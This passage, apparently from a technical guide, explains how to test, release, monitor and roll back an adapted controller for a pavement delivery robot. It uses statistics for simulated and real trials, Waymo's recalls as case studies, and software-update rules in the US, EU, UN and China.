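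High correlations across different policies don't show that a simulator can distinguish two versions of one controller, whose success rates may differ by only a few percentage points. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) comes closer to testing this by comparing successive checkpoints. For one toy-packing policy, simulated and real success both peaked after 5,000 training iterations and had fallen markedly by 7,000. But each checkpoint had only 16 to 27 evaluation episodes. With 20 episodes and a success rate of 70%, the margin of error is about 20 percentage points.

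The delivery vehicle's operator can check a simulator by testing whether it reproduces a fault of known size. In the earlier example, the old controller stops 1.5 m from a kerb without the height correction. If it stops 1 m away in the simulator, the simulated camera or street is wrong, and a good result there for the updated controller would be little evidence that it works on the real vehicle.

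### Correcting simulated results with real trials

A few real trials can reveal and correct a simulator's average bias. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, run some scenarios both in reality and in simulation, and many more in simulation only. In the simpler version of their method, the estimated real success rate is

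average of N simulated results + average of (real − simulated) over n pairs

Suppose the updated controller succeeds in 96% of 1,000 simulated trips. In 50 further scenarios, each run both in simulation and on the street, it succeeds 48 times in simulation and 44 times on the street. The street success rate is 0.08 lower in these scenarios, so the estimated success rate on the street is 0.96 − 0.08 = 0.88.

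The simulation adds precision only if it predicts the outcomes of individual trips well enough. If the two trips that failed in simulation also failed on the street, the method needs about 28% fewer street trials to match the precision of street trials alone. If both succeeded on the street, six other trips must have failed there, and the combined estimate is less precise than one from the street trials alone. Badithela and colleagues report needing 20 to 25% fewer real-world trials in their robot-arm experiments, but also describe a case where the gap between simulation and reality was too large for simulation to help.

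The guarantee holds only if the scenarios are a random sample of those the robot will encounter. If an operator chooses easy streets for the paired trials, the estimate won't apply to harder ones.

### Supervised real runs

In the last test, the updated controller steers on the street while the attendant stays ready to take over. The old and updated versions should drive the same routes in random order, so that the weather or time of day doesn't favour one of them. The old version can be tested only if it is safe enough with the new camera. If possible, the attendant should not know which version is driving, since distrust of the new one could lead to earlier takeovers.

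A run without any failures is encouraging, but it proves less than it seems to. If each trip fails with probability p, the probability of n independent trips without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest failure rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 300 trips without a failure, this upper limit on the failure rate per trip is 0.99%. A vehicle that makes 40 trips a day could still fail about once every two and a half days. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes 2,995 trips without a failure, or about 1,000 hours of supervised driving at 20 minutes per trip. One failure among the 300 trips would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

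The calculation assumes that the trips are independent and represent later use. Three hundred laps of one quiet street in a dry week share the same road and much the same weather and traffic, so for those conditions they are closer to one observation than to 300. A takeover that prevented a collision counts as a failure. Before the trials start, the operator should write down how to classify doubtful takeovers.

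The operator may also want to know whether the updated version drives better than the old one. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) report in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* that comparisons between robot controllers typically use only 10 to 60 trials. They warn that a standard test is valid only if the number of trials is fixed in advance. Adding 20 trials after an unclear result and testing again raises the chance of reporting a false improvement. Their sequential test, STEP, allows a decision after each pair of trials and needed up to 32% fewer trials than earlier sequential tests.

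STEP accepts only success or failure. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, extend the idea to partial credit, such as the share of a route completed. Their method, N-SCORE, starts with an evidence value X = 1 and updates it after every pair of trials:

X ← X · [1 + ξ (r_new − r_old)]

Here r is each version's score between 0 and 1, and ξ is a number between 0 and 1 that the method chooses before the result is known. If the new version is no better, the probability that X ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, so the operator can check X after every pair and stop once it reaches 20. In the example with 25 fixes and 20 new failures, even the best constant ξ, chosen with hindsight, would leave X at only 1.3.

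Snyder and colleagues applied the tests to results from real robot arms on five tasks, with at most 50 trials per policy and task. N-SCORE with partial credit reached a decision on four tasks and needed 286 of a possible 500 trials. STEP, which uses only success or failure, reached a decision on two and needed 376. But an older sequential method needed 260 trials with the same partial scores, so the savings on these tasks came from partial credit and early stopping rather than from N-SCORE's formula. An operator who uses partial credit should count collisions separately, so that better progress on a task can't offset hitting someone.

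### Trying many candidates on the same tests

A training run yields many checkpoints, and an operator who tests them all until one passes can no longer interpret the result in the usual way. Suppose 20 candidates are no better than the old controller, and each has a 5% chance of looking better. If their results are independent, the chance that at least one looks better is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

Candidates tested on the same scenarios tend to succeed and fail together, which usually lowers this figure, but the problem remains.

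A zero-failure result also becomes weaker evidence when many candidates are tested. A controller with a true failure rate of 1% has a 4.9% chance of completing 300 trips without a failure. With 20 such controllers, the chance that at least one does so is 63%. The simplest correction restores 95% confidence by limiting each candidate to a 0.25% chance of passing wrongly. This requires about 600 failure-free trips per candidate instead of 300.

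*AnyRank* (2026) calls this correction inefficient for ranking several policies and instead shifts part of the permitted error from some comparisons to others as evidence comes in. It also warns that hardware tests are often too small for the approximations behind many common statistical methods to hold.

If most candidates don't help, many of those that pass even a properly controlled test can be false positives. Suppose 10 of 100 candidates are real improvements. A test that detects 80% of real improvements, with a 5% false-alarm rate, would on average pass eight of them along with four or five of the other 90. More than a third of the candidates that passed would not be improvements.

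Corrections of this kind cannot repair a test set that has influenced training. If the operator reviews the 20 negative flips and adds similar scenes to the adaptation data, the 20 scenarios should stay in the regression suite, but passing them no longer shows how the controller handles new situations. The final decision therefore depends on the sessions reserved for it, and the next release needs new ones.

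### Accuracy estimates without labels

Labels are expensive, so an operator may hope to estimate accuracy without them. The estimator by Garg and colleagues works on classifiers as follows:

1. It measures the classifier's accuracy on labelled source data, for example 95%.
2. It finds the confidence threshold that 95% of the source examples exceed.
3. It counts how many target examples exceed the same threshold. If 88% do, the estimated target accuracy is 88%.

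Estimating accuracy from the controller's confidence works if the two are related in the same way in both domains. Entropy minimisation can destroy that relation, so the estimate may rise from 88% to 97% without any improvement in actual accuracy.

The Transfer Score by Yang and colleagues only ranks candidates and doesn't estimate their accuracy. Mutual information is one of its components, and both measures favour balanced predictions, so the score is poorly suited to a pavement log.

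P²-TTA's rollback check needs no labels either, but *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* states that it does not directly evaluate collision safety.

None of these checks can be the only release test, because Garg and colleagues proved that any estimate made without labels must fail on some shifts. An average estimate is also a poor measure of performance on rare events, and an estimate computed on stored images cannot show where the controller's own steering would lead. Label-free checks are still useful for discarding a collapsed candidate without taking an hour of the attendant's time.

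### Order of the tests

| Test | Faults it can detect | Faults it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Label-free checks | Collapse, or a sudden change in confidence | Confident errors, such as misjudging every distance |
| Old test suite | Wrong files or scaling, and loss of abilities tested before | Faults that appear only in the new camera's images |
| Labelled target sample | Poor plans from the new camera, including wrong distances | Errors that build up once the controller steers |
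| Paired comparison with the old version | New failures hidden by a better total | Mistakes that both versions make |
| Closed-loop simulation with the new sensor | Drift, unstable steering, and failures too dangerous to stage | Anything the simulator renders or models wrongly |
| Supervised real runs | Problems with real light, timing, brakes and people | Dangers too rare to occur during the trials |

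An update that fails a test should not move on to the next, because later tests cost more and expose people to more risk. If the operator repairs the fault by retraining, the result is a new controller, which starts again at the top of the table with its count of trips without a failure reset to zero.

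## Returning the changed controller to service

An updated controller that has passed its tests may have made only a few hundred trips, all with an attendant close by. A staged release widens its use gradually, so a fault the tests missed affects few people before someone notices it.

### Stages of a release

In the first stage, which developers often call shadow mode, the old controller drives on the height-corrected images while the updated one computes plans from the same images without steering. The software logs both controllers' plans, and a reviewer looks at the moments when they differ by more than, say, half a metre two seconds ahead. If the old controller isn't safe enough with the new camera, the attendant can steer instead.

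Shadow mode has the limits of any open-loop test, but it can reveal faults that don't show up on stored recordings, such as dropped frames or memory that fills up after six hours. Running two models on one computer may slow both, so the operator should first check that the steering model's latency stays the same.

The later stages give the updated controller more freedom. For the delivery vehicle, they might look like this, with invented numbers:

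| Stage | Who steers | Where | Top speed | Needed before the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow | Old controller | Usual routes | 1.4 m/s | 50 hours, and a review of every large disagreement |
| Attended | Updated controller, attendant alongside | Two tested routes | 0.7 m/s | 300 trips |
| Limited | Updated controller, attendant on call | Tested routes in dry daylight | 1.0 m/s | 1,000 trips, including 100 at school times |
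| Wider | Updated controller, attendant on call | All tested routes and weather | 1.4 m/s | Monitoring continues |

An operator with several vehicles would also start with one. Trips at school times are required because a thousand trips during the school holidays would include no school traffic.

### A rollback rule fixed in advance

The operator should write the rollback rule before the release, because people who have spent months on an update will find reasons to keep it. The rule has to specify the events that trigger a rollback, the person who decides and the saved version to restore. One serious event, such as failing to stop for a person, should be enough to trigger a rollback. For minor events, the operator has to choose how many are enough.

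Suppose the old controller needed one takeover per 100 trips. If takeovers are independent, their number in 200 trips follows a Poisson distribution with a mean m of 2, and the chance of at least k takeovers is

P(X ≥ k) = 1 − e^(−m) Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ⁻¹ mⁱ / i!

The table shows how often two possible rules would trigger a rollback within 200 trips:

| Rule | Takeover rate unchanged | Rate doubled | Rate four times as high |
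|---|---|---|---|
| Roll back at 4 takeovers | 14% | 57% | 96% |
| Roll back at 6 takeovers | 2% | 21% | 81% |

The second rule rarely gives a false alarm, but it would miss a doubling of the takeover rate about four times out of five. In the attended stage, a false alarm leads to little more than a few days of checks, so the stricter rule is better there. If the old version isn't safe with the new camera, rolling back means taking the vehicle out of service.

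Monitoring should use the same definitions as the tests, and every logged event should include the software version. Failures should be counted per encounter, for example per pedestrian crossing the vehicle's path, because a monthly total would rise when the vehicle makes more trips, even if its driving had not changed.

### How Waymo approves a release

*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò and colleagues, 2025) sets out Waymo's guidelines for approving driving software. It treats approval as an assessment of the risk that remains if a particular new version goes into use. The guidelines do not depend on one technical design, so other developers can apply them, but they assume the developer already has a working safety management system.

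*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes how Waymo monitors whether its vehicles' performance in testing or deployment meets the metrics its readiness review relied on. Waymo uses the same methods for different vehicle platforms and for decisions to deploy in new environments. The delivery vehicle's operator can copy this monitoring by keeping the pass criteria from the final test and checking each week's performance against them.

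In both documents, a company describes its own process. Waymo's recall filings give more detail on how the process works in practice. The Field Safety Committee reviews events on the road and can order an urgent fix or restrict where the cars drive. A separate Safety Board decides whether to recall them. A small operator may not have two committees, but the person who trained the update should not be the only one who decides whether it stays in service.

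### The school-bus recall

Waymo's record in 2025 and 2026 includes several faults that appeared or came back after an update. Its filings describe software updates and do not mention self-supervised adaptation, so the record is evidence about re-validation and monitoring but doesn't show whether any adaptation method works.

In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, Waymo traces a fault to its software release of August 20, 2025. The cars already had a feature that moved them out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. The release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After this change, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, so the car drove on while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm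 out.

Testing only the new predictions could have missed the fault, because the feature that made the cars drive on had not changed. Updating an encoder carries the same risk. If the delivery vehicle has an old rule that makes it move aside for wheelchairs, the encoder's new features could trigger that rule at the wrong moment. The operator therefore has to test the whole vehicle, including the parts the update did not change.

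Waymo deployed the release broadly in mid-September, and its monitoring recorded the first known event on September 22. NHTSA opened an investigation on October 17 because of media reports, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Waymo's engineers found the cause that month while looking into a rise in such events. On October 30, the Field Safety Committee decided to release a fix outside the normal schedule, and Waymo installed it in stages on all 3,067 affected cars between November 5 and 17.

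The fix was complete 56 days after the first known event. Waymo repaired the fault with new software instead of going back to the release before August 20. Waymo did not explain that choice in the filing, but an older release may lack later repairs that the cars need. Waymo attributed 12 police citations to the fault, the last on November 14, and reported no collisions.

### Incidents after the fix

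Waymo's cars continued to pass school buses. The school district in Austin, Texas, told CBS News that Waymo had received its 20th citation of the school year by December 1 (*U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*). The district had documented 23 incidents by late January (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). These figures are higher than Waymo's 12 at least partly because Waymo counted only citations that it linked to the August fault.

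At least one later incident had a different immediate cause. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes an incident in Austin on January 12. A Waymo car stopped for a school bus and sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. There was no crash. Tests of the driving model alone could not have found this failure. The delivery vehicle's tests should also cover the attendant's answers to its requests for help.

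In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether the fix had been adequate. The agency did so because most of the incidents it had identified came after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Waymo replied that it had improved the cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March 2026.

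NHTSA's finding shows that violations continued after the fix, but the fix may still have made them less frequent. The August release was in broad use for about nine weeks before the fix was complete, and the query opened about 50 weeks after that. If, to take invented numbers, there were 40 incidents in the first period and 60 in the second, the rate would have fallen from 4.4 a week to 1.2. School holidays or changes in the fleet would also affect the comparison, so an investigator would need the number of school-bus encounters in each period to judge the fix properly.

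Such failures can be too rare for a test before release to catch. Blad quotes Waymo's chief safety officer as saying that its cars safely handle thousands of school-bus encounters each week. If a controller failed in one encounter per 1,000, a fleet with 2,000 encounters a week would have about two failures in that time, but a test of 300 encounters would show none 74% of the time. Monitoring after release is therefore the only realistic way to find some faults, and the operator has to decide beforehand how to respond to the first one.

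### When operating limits do not hold

While engineers look for a cause, the operator can restrict where or when the vehicle drives. Waymo did this quickly on motorways. Its amended filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), covers 3,871 vehicles and describes these steps:

1. On April 11 and 19, 2026, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo's committee met on April 20 and restricted motorway driving until the company had improved how it tracked and responded to closures.
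2. On May 18, seven cars near San Francisco drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. The committee restricted motorway driving again the next day.
3. On June 16, Waymo began installing software that recognised construction zones better, gave them higher priority than other hazards and slowed the car near them. It began to resume motorway driving on June 25, and all the cars had the update by June 29.

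An operator who repairs only the observed failure may leave similar ones in place. The April measures dealt with ramp signs and planned closures, but in May the cars made a different mistake. After a missed ramp sign, the regression tests should also include cones, barriers and a worker waving a flag.

The June update did not solve the problem either. In November, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, and another tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on November 11. The department said the new incidents came despite an earlier restriction and after corrective actions, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond to construction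 zones and emergency vehicles before the department will consider lifting the ban.

Waymo then stopped motorway service in all its US markets, though it may still test outside California with human safety drivers, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. This returned it to the attended stage in the table above. It also filed two recalls on November 19, one for closed freeway lanes and one for intersections where a person directs traffic. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo had already completed the remedy for the second but was still working on the first. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that the recalls covered 4,488 vehicles, which he describes as all of Waymo's driverless cars.

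In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo states that on faster roads its cars might slow for a flooded lane but not stop. A letter from NHTSA describes a temporary remedy of tighter weather limits and updated maps, which all affected cars had by April 20, 2026. CBS News reports that Waymo still paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets.

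An operating limit works only if something reliably detects when it applies. A planned closure can be on the map, but an unannounced one has to be recognised on the road, perhaps by the same software that caused the problem. If the delivery vehicle must not drive in snow, the operator should base that limit on a weather service and a daily check by the attendant, because the updated controller may no longer recognise snow.

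Operators can also delay limiting their service because they would lose business. In November 2025 the Austin school district asked Waymo to stop operating while pupils were getting on and off buses. A district spokesperson told CBS News that the company refused. An operator that has already written such a limit into its rollback rule doesn't have to negotiate it after an incident.

### What US law requires

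US federal law does not require car manufacturers to get approval before changing driving software. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA acts mainly when a safety defect appears. Under section 30118 of Title 49 of the US Code, quoted in NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes*, a manufacturer that learns of a defect and decides in good faith that it affects safety must notify the government and the vehicles' owners.

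Fixing the software first does not remove the duty to file a recall. Between 2022 and 2024, Waymo cars had at least seven low-speed crashes with chains, gates and similar barriers. All 1,212 affected cars had new software by late December 2024, but Waymo still had to file a recall in 2025. In a letter about that recall, NHTSA stated that a manufacturer may not sell a vehicle with a reported defect until it has applied the remedy, and asked for eight quarterly progress reports.

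States can require permission in advance. California's approval covers a set of operating conditions, and a company must apply again to widen them. After the Department of Motor Vehicles approved broader operating conditions for Waymo on November 21, 2025, the company also asked the state's Public Utilities Commission to approve a new passenger safety plan (Waymo, *Advice Letter 0004*).

The federal recall rules may not cover the delivery vehicle, because they define a motor vehicle as one made mainly for public streets, roads and highways. City or state rules for pavement robots may apply instead.

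### Rules in other countries, and technical standards

UN Regulation No. 156 covers software updates for cars, vans, lorries, buses and some other vehicles in countries that apply it, including EU members. The manufacturer needs a certified system for managing updates. For each update, it must assess and record whether the change affects anything the authorities approved. If so, the manufacturer must go back to the approval authority. When an over-the-air installation fails, the vehicle must be able to restore the previous version or reach a safe state. This rollback does not help when an update installs correctly but makes the vehicle drive badly.

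UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, also requires the manufacturer to monitor for safety problems after the vehicles are on the road and report critical ones to the authority.

The EU AI Act requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk AI system is substantially modified. A modification is substantial if the original assessment did not plan for it and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or changes the system's intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn in use, the Act exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and documented. A system that learns only offline may not count as continuing to learn, but the definition of a substantial modification already excludes changes planned in the original assessment.

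The Act also makes a company that substantially modifies a high-risk system its provider, with the provider's duties. An operator who adapts a purchased controller without the developer's involvement could therefore become its provider.

Most of the EU AI Act does not apply directly to ordinary cars, because EU vehicle-approval law covers them. As adopted in 2024, the Act did apply to AI safety components in machinery that needs an outside assessment, which might include a pavement robot. The operator should check whether the amended text still does. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that the high-risk duties now start on December 2, 2027, or on August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

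**China** requires car makers to file an over-the-air update with the authorities before sending it out, under a joint notice that the industry ministry and the market regulator issued in February 2025. If the update changes technical parameters that the government approved, the maker first needs approval for the changed product. A national standard, GB 44496-2024, sets technical requirements for vehicle software updates.

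Two standards give more detail on the safety argument, although neither is binding unless a law or contract refers to it. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI in road vehicles throughout its life, including monitoring in operation and reassessment after changes. UL 4600 covers autonomous products and requires developers to maintain an up-to-date safety case. It uses safety performance indicators, which are measurements used to check whether a claim in the safety case still holds. If the delivery vehicle's safety case includes the claim that the vehicle stops for people at crossings, each failure to stop is evidence against that claim, even if nobody is hurt.

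### Approving a planned change beforehand

The US Food and Drug Administration has a scheme that suits repeated model updates better than recalls do. A manufacturer of a medical device that uses AI can submit a predetermined change control plan when it applies to sell the device. If the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can later make the changes it describes without a new application. The agency's guidance asks for three parts:

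1. **A description of the modifications.** It states which changes the manufacturer intends to make and what they should achieve.
2. **A modification protocol.** It sets out the data, the retraining method, the tests with their pass criteria, and how the update reaches users.
3. **An impact assessment.** It weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and how the changes affect one another.

If an update fails the tests in the protocol, the manufacturer cannot release it under the plan.

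The delivery vehicle's developer and operator could write such a plan together, even if no regulator asks for one. It might permit an encoder update when a replacement camera has the same position and lens but renders colours differently. It would list the recordings to collect, the weights that may change, the final test sessions and the rollback rule. A camera at another height would need a separate review.

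The scheme only partly suits driving controllers. A developer can test a tumour-detection device on stored scans with known answers, but the protocol for a driving controller would also need closed-loop tests and supervised trips. The impact assessment also depends on how well its writers foresee side effects. Waymo's August release changed predictions about other road users, and the assessment would have had to link that change to a feature for moving out of a bus's way.
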